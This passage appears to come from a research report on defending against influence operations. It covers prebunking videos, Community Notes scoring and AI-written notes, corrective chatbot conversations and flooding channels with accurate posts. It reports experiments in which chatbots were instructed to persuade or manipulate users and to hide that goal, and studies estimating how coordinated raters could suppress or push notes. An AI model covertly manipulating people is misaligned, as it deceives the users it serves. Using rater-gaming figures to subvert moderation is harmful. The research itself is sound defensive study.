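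Inoculation against techniques covers more content than inoculation against specific claims, but it had smaller effects in a meta-analysis cited by Maertens and colleagues. A viewer who has learned about false dichotomies still has to notice one in an unfamiliar post, which is harder than recognising a claim they have already seen refuted.

### What people learn from a short video

In the laboratory, the five videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had smaller effects, of 0.10 to 0.32, on people's judgement of which posts were trustworthy and their willingness to share them, and not all of these effects were statistically significant.

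Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of these viewers saw a test question asking which manipulation technique, if any, a headline used. The researchers collected 22,632 answers from these viewers and from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers were about five percentage points more likely to answer correctly. The gain ranged from almost nothing for one emotional headline to roughly ten points for a headline that presented a false choice between better schools and less street crime. The average gain was just below the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

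Google has since run much larger campaigns. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three videos that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Its survey of 19,735 people found improvements of about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations in recognising manipulation and in decisions about sharing. With effects of that size, the average viewer would do better than 53% to 65% of non-viewers. Videos lasting 50 seconds worked more consistently than 20-second ones, but short advertising slots are cheaper and people are more likely to sit through them.

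An even shorter video produced the largest gain outside a laboratory. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, aimed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation at 375,597 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34. Its weakened example of manipulation was an invented headline claiming that yoga causes "terrifying full body cancer". In a later two-answer poll, 59.6% of treated users correctly identified the manipulation in another headline, compared with 38.2% of the control group. The difference of about 21 percentage points remained five months later.

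This result is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only 806 people answered the first poll, or about 0.2% of the number the campaign reached. Instagram's advertising system did not allow full randomisation, and the researchers polled only treated users who had watched at least half the video. To get 403 answers from each group, they had to show the poll to 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the treatment group. Treated users were therefore about four times as likely to respond. This difference suggests that self-selection affected the two groups unequally, although the researchers argue otherwise. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation and then answer a quiz about it may already have been better at spotting manipulation.

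### Better judgement or more suspicion

Recognising more manipulation is a benefit only if people do not also start rejecting sound content. Suppose a reader flags 60 of 100 false headlines as false, along with 30 of 100 true ones. After training, the reader flags 70 of the false headlines. If the reader still flags 30 true ones, they have become better at telling true from false. If they now flag 40, they have probably just become more suspicious. By the standard measure in signal detection theory, their ability to tell true from false has not improved in this second case.

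A 2023 reanalysis by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this theory to games that teach people about misinformation. In the best-known game, *Bad News*, the player acts as a producer of fake news. Nearly all the data on that game showed that players became more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* later tested the game on Indian headlines and again found no evidence that it improved this ability.

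Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos helped people tell true posts from false ones without making them more sceptical in general. The larger data set makes this the stronger result, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as using false posts that are unrealistically easy to identify, combining them will not remove it.

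The choice of test items seems to matter. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 7,286 people headlines based on actual news, both true and false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise the manipulative wording but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at that only when they also received an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether content is true, and the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. Platforms can also build these prompts into sharing.

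Spotting emotional language is useful, but checking whether a claim is true is a separate skill. Emotional wording is an unreliable sign of falsehood, because a true report of a massacre may be full of frightening language and a forged document may be completely dry.

### Whether people change what they share

Evidence that prebunking changes behaviour is weaker. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made people believe misinformation less but did not reduce their intention to share it. That finding is uncertain, because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

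People scrolling through social media aren't told to look for manipulation, as they are in a quiz. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the emotional-manipulation video in an imitation social media feed, where participants had to watch it partway through. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts made to test that technique. Adding posts that used other techniques removed the effect on sharing, and the video also failed in feeds of real tweets. Viewers apparently applied what they had learned only when the rest of the feed reminded them of it.

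Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure what people actually share online. In two campaigns, in 2021 and 2022, they advertised either the inoculation video or an unrelated one to followers of Twitter accounts that had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in the emotional tone of what people posted or in how often they linked to unreliable news sites. In the first campaign, such sites made up 0.47% of the links each group posted.

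However, the researchers could not have detected a modest effect from these campaigns. For privacy reasons, Twitter targeted only a random 30% of the users on the researchers' lists and did not tell the researchers which ones. Many of those users never saw the advertisement, and the researchers estimate only about 7.5% of their sample did. If the video had reduced unreliable links by a tenth among people who saw it, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 0.470% to about 0.467%. The researchers also found that they could get significant results in opposite directions by varying the length of the period they compared around the start of the campaign, from an hour to several days, so a less careful team could have reported that the campaign succeeded.

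The field evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than campaign publicity often implies. A short video can help some people name a manipulation technique when asked. Nobody has yet shown that it changes what they share on a real platform, though the studies so far could easily have missed a small change.

### How quickly the effect fades

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how long inoculation lasts. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations. The last column is for people who received a booster after eight or nine days, and its figure for the video uses the most effective of the three boosters tested.

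| Treatment | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional manipulation | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The video had the smallest initial effect, but most of it lasted. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The treatments differed in content and in how success was measured, so the table is a better guide to how each one fades than to which is best. Estimates for the same treatment also vary. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effect of the same emotional-manipulation video faded within 48 hours.

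How much people remembered best predicted whether they were still resistant. This also explains which boosters worked. A video that reviewed how to spot manipulative language raised the effect at 29 days from 0.23 to 0.44. Showing the original video again raised it only to 0.25, and a video that repeated just the threat of misinformation raised it to 0.26. A campaign that keeps showing people the same advertisement may therefore be wasting money.

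The benefit of practising with software does not seem to last either. Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, gave people a browser tool that highlighted possible propaganda in a news article and explained it or added context. Their critical-thinking scores were higher while they used the tool but fell as soon as they read another article without it, and a week later there was no gain. One use may be too little to learn from, and people may also rely on such a tool instead of learning to spot propaganda themselves.

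These patterns make the Instagram result look stranger. The difference between the groups was 21 points at first and 22 points five months later, so the effect of a 19-second video apparently did not fade. The researchers suggest that a message about a single technique is easy to remember, and they acknowledge that more motivated users may have answered the second poll. The stable gap could also mean that the groups differed before anyone saw the video.

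### The cost of one more person who recognises a technique

The Twitter campaigns provide a rough price. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues spent $15,563 on advertisements and got 140,892 video views, or about 11 cents per view. About half of those views were of the unrelated control video, but there is no obvious reason why a view of the inoculation video should cost more. If each view produces the five-point gain measured on YouTube, 20 views produce one extra person who recognises the technique:

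$0.11 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $2.20

That cost assumes none of the effect fades. If 78% of it remains after a month, as the ratio of the two video figures in the table suggests, the cost per person who still recognises the technique rises to about $2.80. Getting an extra million people to recognise the technique would require 20 million views and cost $2.2 million, before any fading.

The calculation combines a price from one platform with an effect from another, and both could be wrong for a new campaign. The YouTube videos were about three times as long as the one on Twitter. Advertising can also be much cheaper, since van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 per thousand appearances of their Instagram advertisement, compared with about $63 on Twitter. At that lower price, if the same share of appearances led to a view as on Twitter, the cost per extra person would be about 29 cents.

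The bigger uncertainty is how often recognising a technique leads people to reject false claims. If only one in ten of the extra people who recognise a technique rejects a false claim they would otherwise have believed, the cost per false belief prevented is $22 instead of $2.20. If Pennycook and colleagues' result holds outside their experiments, the fraction could be close to zero unless people are also prompted to think about accuracy.

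Even so, prebunking has an unusual advantage as a defence against cheap content, because its cost depends on the size of the audience and how quickly people forget, rather than on how much the operator publishes. For $2.20, an operator could buy about 370 automated posts at the $0.006 each estimated earlier. But if the operator publishes a thousand times as much using the same technique, the defender does not need to buy more views.

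### Warnings against persuasive chatbots

Most of these experiments used human-written posts or headlines. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether prebunking carries over to AI conversations, where manipulative replies may be mixed with helpful ones and the user has to respond in the moment. Recent experiments suggest that a much simpler warning can help.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can make mistakes, can present information selectively and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. In the second experiment, telling people which way the chatbot would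 argue did not reduce the change significantly more than the general warning alone. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

This treatment is mostly forewarning, with no weakened example and no refutation of a particular argument. The warning is therefore easy to produce and usable against any claim, but it is hard to tell whether it made people more discerning. The topics, such as housing policy and family values, have reasonable arguments on both sides. The experiments do not show whether the warning would stop people from accepting good evidence from a chatbot trying to correct a false belief. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so its effect a month later is unknown.

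A longer treatment, tested on AI-written claims, worked less well on people. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They then wrote a briefing that explained which strategies are common and which tend to appear together, and reminded readers that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false.

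The researchers randomly assigned 749 Americans to this briefing, a shorter alternative or none. Each person rated how believable they found 20 claims, including 13 false ones written by AI. The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but this was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and by only 0.04 for those on familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall. This is promising for new claims that nobody has checked yet, but it depends on people's own reports of what was familiar. People were also more likely to drop out if they had to study the strategies, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated.

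Guo and colleagues also tested what would happen if an operator used the same knowledge. They had a language model write 2,000 false claims, some of them with guidance about which strategies to combine. The guidance raised average believability from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. Giving readers the full briefing more than cancelled this gain, but these readers were simulated by a language model that rated the claims while playing the part of American adults. In the main experiment, the same model improved by 1.29 points after the briefing, more than five times as much as real people did. The test therefore suggests that a briefed model could help to screen content, but it provides little evidence about whether briefed people could withstand an operator who had read the same briefing.

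### What a warning cannot reveal

An operator can avoid the techniques that people have learned to recognise. About 65% of the fact-checked claims in Guo and colleagues' collection contained an emotional appeal, so people trained to spot emotional manipulation would miss about a third of them. The operator can remove emotional language from the rest with one more instruction to a language model. The most persuasive chatbots in Kobi Hackenburg's experiments relied on information rather than emotional language.

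True but selective content is especially hard to prebunk. When a post links to genuine news, as the Chinese data-centre posts did, a reader could check every fact and find nothing wrong, and claim-specific prebunking would have no false claim to refute. People can learn from the AI-literacy warning that a chatbot may emphasise one side, but not what the chatbot has left out.

Fake consensus is hard to recognise for a different reason. The deception lies in how the accounts are related, and a reader usually sees only a handful of comments. Defenders can warn readers that some commenters are fake, but the warning does not help readers work out which ones. If Cyabra's estimate for the discussion of Russian drones over Poland is right, a reader who distrusted everyone there would have been wrong about nearly four people in five.

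Warnings can reduce a hidden sponsor's influence, but only if they disclose what the sponsor is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot. It shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group realised it was AI anyway. When the researchers also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

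Influence operators will not provide that disclosure themselves. The editors who published the Iranian operators' articles needed to know that the writers did not exist. A general warning given in advance could not have told them that, and neither could a lesson in emotional manipulation or a label saying that a chatbot had improved the English.

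## Correcting false claims and exposing operations

Unlike a general warning, corrections and public exposure give people specific facts to act on. An editor who learns that a writer does not exist can withdraw the writer's articles, and a reader who learns that a document is forged can stop relying on it. Someone has to discover these facts first, so corrections and exposure usually come after part of the audience has seen the content.

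### How a correction affects belief

Corrections usually work, but not completely. *When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies that found a moderate average effect. People often keep drawing conclusions from the false claim after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

Naming the operation behind a forgery can strengthen a correction. Suppose a forged invoice persuades a reader that a minister bought a villa with aid money. If the correction says only that the minister did not buy the villa, the invoice remains unexplained and the reader may stay suspicious. Saying who forged it, and why, gives the reader another explanation for the invoice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people need such an alternative explanation before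 a false claim loses its influence.

Repetition makes false claims harder to correct, because people find a claim more believable the more often they see it, even if they know enough to reject it. A picture can make a claim more believable even if the picture provides no evidence. Operators can now produce hundreds of versions of a claim with matching images for very little money. A correction that restates the claim also makes it more familiar.

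Corrections can also fail because people distrust whoever issues them. Some early research found that corrections could backfire and strengthen the false belief, but larger replications cast doubt on how common this is. In Müller and Holzinger's experiment, 39% of responses to ordinary fact-checks moved away from the truth. The fact-checks also did worst among people who trusted institutions most, the opposite of what would happen if distrust were the cause. But the experiment had only 45 participants, split among three treatments and three types of outlook, and about five people per combination is too few to support either result.

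### How Community Notes selects a correction

Community Notes on X is the best-measured correction system. Meta has adopted X's published algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Before the public can see the note, other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). About once an hour, an algorithm recalculates every note's score from all the ratings. If a note passes, X holds it briefly and then displays it under the post. Further ratings can remove the note until two weeks after it was written, when X locks the decision.

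A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so the algorithm looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last two terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note (f_n), which the algorithm infers from past ratings and places on a scale that roughly follows the political left and right. X displays a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

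Suppose 50 left-leaning raters call a note about a Republican politician helpful. The algorithm attributes most of their support to f_u × f_n, because a shared viewpoint can explain it, and i_n stays low. If 25 right-leaning raters also call the note helpful, i_n rises, because a shared viewpoint doesn't explain why both groups agree.

The number of ratings matters too. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the algorithm in effect gives every note about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to its score:

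i_n = r × k/(k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and r is the average support that generosity and viewpoint cannot explain. The table shows how much support a note needs to reach 0.40.

| Ratings received | Average support needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 (practically impossible) |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.42 |

The rule stops a handful of early raters from getting a bad note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had passed all the main checks except the score. A third of them would have passed the score check too if further ratings had been as favourable as those they already had. Many will never get those ratings, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

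### What a note does, and when it arrives

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 X posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way but never received a visible note. Once the note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison. Over a post's lifetime, reposts fell by only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of them came before the note.

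Since views fell much less than reposts, most later readers still saw the post, but with a correction underneath. If the platform had deleted the post, they would have seen neither the claim nor the correction. The study measured what people did with the posts, so it cannot show how many believed the correction.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found a larger drop in reposts, 62.0%, using posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The effect grew from about 25% in the first two months to about 70% by the end, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. A visible note also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. In both studies, some of the decline could come from news reports or replies that debunked the same posts at about the same time.

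The median note in Chuai and colleagues' data appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but half of a post's reposts came within 6.25 hours on average. The half-life formula used earlier for removal gives a rough estimate of the effect of this delay. If a note cuts later reposts by 62%, it prevents a share of all reposts equal to 0.62 × 2^(−t/6.25), where t is the delay in hours.

| Delay | Reposts prevented by a note | Reposts prevented by deletion |
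|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55% | 90% |
| 6 hours | 32% | 51% |
| 18 hours | 8% | 14% |
| 4 days | almost none | almost none |

The 8% for a typical note is close to the 11.6% that Slaughter and colleagues measured. Adding a note after six hours prevents more reposts than deleting the post after 18 hours, so a slow platform gains more from acting sooner than from acting more harshly. Professional fact-checkers are often even slower. Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 US midterms in which the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

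Research cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that 91% of posts with a proposed note never get a visible one. Some of those proposed notes were wrong or unnecessary, but Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite another study in which X never displayed an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts for which one had been proposed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that this was more likely on political and health posts.

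### What AI-written notes have changed

X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. Columbia Journalism Review found early on that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

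Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that X also displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. The researchers all work on Community Notes for X's owner and built its most productive AI writer. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a person. AI probably added no more than that to coverage, because people might have written some of those notes if AI had not done so first.

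R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compared AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Median time from writing to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| "Not helpful" ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

The first row may overstate how well AI writers do compared with people, because the AI writers mostly work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone sees. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

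Even so, raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes on average. The AI notes usually came later because X released a post to the AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less bias, but more often called them unnecessary, typically because the program had fact-checked a joke or an opinion. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a limitation against influence operations that use synthetic images. Li and Bakker think specialised detection tools could help.

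Having people and AI collaborate on a single note has worked less well so far. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), only 1.8% of collaborative notes became visible. Half of them had five raters or fewer, and many were on posts with no other proposed notes.

AI has made notes faster to write but not to rate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that, in a sample of health posts, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to write and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. Miller and colleagues' system receives posts through several lists, and the median post in the largest list is about three hours old. Adding the R Street Institute's figure of six hours for a verdict gives a total delay of about nine hours. A note that appeared after nine hours would prevent about 23% of reposts. That would be a substantial improvement on 8%, but the estimate assumes that notes are written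 instantly and combines medians from different samples.

A second limit is that notes go to popular posts. The noted posts in Slaughter and colleagues' study averaged 2.7 million views, and Miller and colleagues' software is designed to skip posts that seem unlikely to attract the ten or so ratings a note needs. Focusing on popular posts is a sensible use of volunteers' time, and it is suited to countering operations like Storm-1516, whose invented stories spread through real users whom platforms have no grounds to remove. But an operation that publishes thousands of barely noticed posts will seldom receive a note on any of them. Notes also do little against fake consensus, since a comment that merely agrees with someone contains no false claim to correct.

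### Whether coordinated raters can block or push notes

Truong and colleagues tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that dishonest raters could suppress the notes they targeted if they made up 5–20% of all raters. If about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes. X's data contain roughly 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be 180,000 accounts. An operator who wants to block one note needs far fewer, because the result depends on the share of dishonest raters among those who rate that note.

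Raters can also push weak notes through. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Gaming Consensus* that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. Several of the researchers work for X, which has since added countermeasures. Neither study tested all of X's defences or identified an influence operation that had manipulated notes. The risk still matters because the system's authority depends on apparent agreement between opponents, which a network of fake personas tries to imitate.

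### Conversations that correct beliefs

Unlike a note, which has to answer everyone in a few lines, a chatbot can respond to one person's particular reasons for believing a claim. Costello and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory and having a chatbot respond with counter-evidence. According to Rani and colleagues' summary, belief fell by 22% and the change lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counter-evidence, so facts seem to matter more than a friendly manner or the novelty of talking to a machine.

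Rani and colleagues then asked whether such conversations also teach people to judge new claims. Over a month, 67 participants decided whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week accuracy without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The participants may have come to rely on the chatbot, but there was no comparison group without it, so fatigue or harder items could also explain the decline. Each unaided test also had only four new items.

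The study probably overstates how useful the chatbot would be in practice. Before the experiment began, the researchers removed six of 55 news items because the system had misclassified them, whereas real users would sometimes get confident but wrong answers.

People must also choose to have a corrective conversation. Users on X already ask its chatbot, Grok, whether posts are true, but people who ask have begun to doubt, and convinced believers have less reason to start. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation, nearly all of it for advertising. At that rate, a million conversations would cost about $3.7 million, and recruiting people who distrust official sources could cost more.

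### Naming the operation

Exposing an operation shows who is behind a message, but not whether the message is true. When OpenAI disclosed the Chinese campaign about data centres, readers had good reason to doubt that as many Americans were angry as the comments suggested, but no reason to doubt the genuine news stories about electricity prices that the comments linked to. Exposure improves discernment only if people make this distinction, and X's announcement about 200,000 Chinese accounts made that harder.

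There is little direct evidence on how much people change their minds after learning that a real operation misled them. The nearest comparison is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which revealing a campaign chatbot's hidden instructions halved its effect on attitudes. Exposing a real operation is likely to do less, since exposure usually comes months later, reaches only some of the people who saw the content, and may not mention the claim they remember.

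The practical case for exposing an operation is stronger when the information reaches people who can act on it, such as editors, a front organisation's staff and investigators at other companies. They need specifics, like the details from Anthropic that helped OpenAI recognise an operator it had already disrupted.

Publicity can also spread a failed operation's claims to people the operation never reached. The 85 Chinese accounts on X that Meta named in 2023 and X later removed had 5,739 followers in total. Suppose, generously, that all of these were real people and that 5% of them, or 287, believed a false claim from the accounts. If a news story about the network repeated the claim to a million readers, it would do net harm if more than about 0.03% of them believed it, even if the story also corrected all 287. If the claim had already reached three million people and 5% believed it, there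 would be 150,000 believers, and the story would have to mislead more than 15% of its readers to do net harm.

This supports Nimmo's advice to keep quiet about small operations and speak promptly about large ones. Investigators can still send account names to platforms without publishing anything, or describe how a network behaved without repeating its stories. Governments and fact-checkers face the same choice, although ignoring a fake like the one about La Paz's water supply would also have been risky.

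### Which costs fall for defenders

Volunteers' time is now the main cost of a visible note. R Street Institute assumes that each rating takes 1.5 minutes, so the 304 ratings per displayed AI note take 7.6 hours, even if the writing is free. At the institute's figure of $15 an hour, that time is worth $114, which would buy an operator about 19,000 automated posts at $0.006 each. Human notes take nearly 23 hours of rating each, so AI has cut the cost of a correction by about two-thirds, compared with nearly 99% for the cost of a post in the earlier example.

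Platforms could publish more notes, and publish them sooner, using the ratings they already have. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already displayed, and its opposition is no stronger. In a replay on 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 extra notes, which raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's system published. Notes that both systems published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner, which by the formula above would prevent only about one more repost in a hundred.

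Reusing notes could save much more time. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) examined 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Nearly half of the 916 matching posts appeared after X had approved a note, so a correction could have gone up immediately. The researchers' software, which uses a language model to check whether a note fits a new post, would cost about $151 per million posts, or around $135 a day at the test's volume of about 890,000 posts a day. Because the software compares meaning as well as wording, an operator cannot evade it just by having a model rephrase the same claim.

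About 27% of the matches were wrong, too many for a platform to attach labels without human review. In one type of error, the software attached a note about a named celebrity to a post that mentioned only "that guy". A newly invented story also has no approved note to reuse, because no one has checked it yet.

AI programs that write corrections also depend on earlier human work. The sources they cite most include Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. They can find and summarise an article that disproves a claim in seconds, but they have nothing to cite until a reporter has contacted the supposed author of a document or an official has checked the records. An operator who uses AI to invent 500 different stories, instead of rewording one, creates 500 stories to investigate, although only those that find an audience need investigating.

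## Flooding channels with accurate content

Instead of answering invented stories one at a time, defenders could publish so much accurate material about a subject that people seldom come across the false material. If a language model writes an operator's posts for a tenth of a cent each, it can write a health agency's posts for the same price, so a government could outpublish most influence operations on even a small budget. How much this would achieve depends on how much more attention accurate material gets when more of it is published.

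### A model of competition for attention

Suppose defenders publish d posts on a subject and operators publish m. A simple model divides the attention between them:

Defenders' share = d^γ / (d^γ + m^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly visibility depends on the number of posts. If γ is 1, each side's share of the attention equals its share of the posts. If γ is 0, the number of posts makes no difference. Between 0 and 1, extra posts help, but each one adds less than the one before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) found this pattern for politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter. The table shows the defenders' share of the attention when operators publish 1,000 posts.

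| Defenders' posts | Share if γ = 1 | Share if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 59% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 81,000 | 99% | 90% |

Doubling output from 1,000 to 2,000 posts raises the defenders' share of attention by 17 percentage points if γ is 1, but by only 9 if γ is 0.5. This is because the ratio of their attention to the operators' is (d/m)^γ, so doubling d doubles the ratio in the first case but multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.41, in the second. To get 90% of the attention, defenders need nine times as many posts as the operators if γ is 1, and 81 times as many if γ is 0.5.

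Generating another 80,000 posts would cost only $80, but defenders also have to make sure the posts are true. At the $0.18 per post estimated earlier for a propagandist's light editing, human review would cost about $14,400, and real fact-checking would cost more. If nobody checked and 1% of the posts contained an error, the defenders would publish about 800 false posts. Operators don't have to pay for fact-checking. They could also publish 81 times as much, which would return the defenders' share to 50% and give readers 81 times as many posts to scroll through.

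A low γ also limits what operators can achieve. If they publish 100 times as many posts as the defenders, the defenders keep 1% of the attention when γ is 1 and 9% when it is 0.5. So if flooding a platform with accurate posts works, flooding it with false ones should too.

The model leaves out ordinary users' posts. Suppose a hashtag has 10,000 posts, 100 of them from an influence operation, and every post gets equal attention. If a government adds 10,000 accurate posts, the operation's share of the attention falls from 1% to 0.5%. Ordinary users' share falls from 99% to 49.5%, so nearly all the attention the government gains comes from people who had nothing to do with the operation.

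### Whether accurate posts compete equally

The formula also assumes that a true post attracts as much attention as a false one. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and found that false stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted, partly because they seemed more novel. The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, so the comparison may not hold for routine news.

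If that 70% advantage carried over fully to attention, defenders who matched the operators' output would get 37% of the attention. To get an equal share, they would need 1.7 times as many posts if γ is 1, and almost three times as many if γ is 0.5. More interesting posts would help in either case, but defenders have less freedom to write them because they cannot invent stories, such as one about a minister's yacht.

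### What states have gained from volume

China's government was flooding social media long before language models could write posts. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) uses leaked emails from a district propaganda office to identify more than 43,000 posts by people working for the government. It estimates that such people wrote about 448 million posts a year nationwide. Most of the posts praised China or the Communist Party's history, and few argued with critics. They came in bursts, often when the authorities might have feared protests.

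Distraction differs from the contest in the model because it can reduce the attention available to both sides of an argument. It can also use accurate content, so accuracy alone does not make flooding benign. King, Pan and Roberts measured what the Chinese government published but not whether the posts calmed anyone. The government could also censor competing posts, an advantage that defenders in a democracy would not have. It has less control over platforms abroad, where Hanhijärvi lists mass distribution of pro-Chinese content as one part of a strategy that also includes harassment and targeted disinformation.

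Adding more accounts may eventually stop helping. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 UK election campaign. It classed 1,192 accounts as coordinated because their retweets were unusually similar, but did not establish whether the accounts were fake. The share of links between coordinated and ordinary accounts rose as coordinated accounts made up more of a cascade (the chain of retweets from one post), but only until they made up about half of it. The paper concludes that adding more coordinated accounts beyond that point does not draw in more ordinary users.

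Simple arithmetic may explain much of that ceiling. If a fraction x of the accounts in a cascade is coordinated and links form at random, the expected fraction of links between the two groups is 2x(1 − x). That fraction also peaks at 50%, when x is 50%, because beyond that point too few ordinary accounts remain to link to. Because the study counted retweets, it cannot show how many people saw a post.

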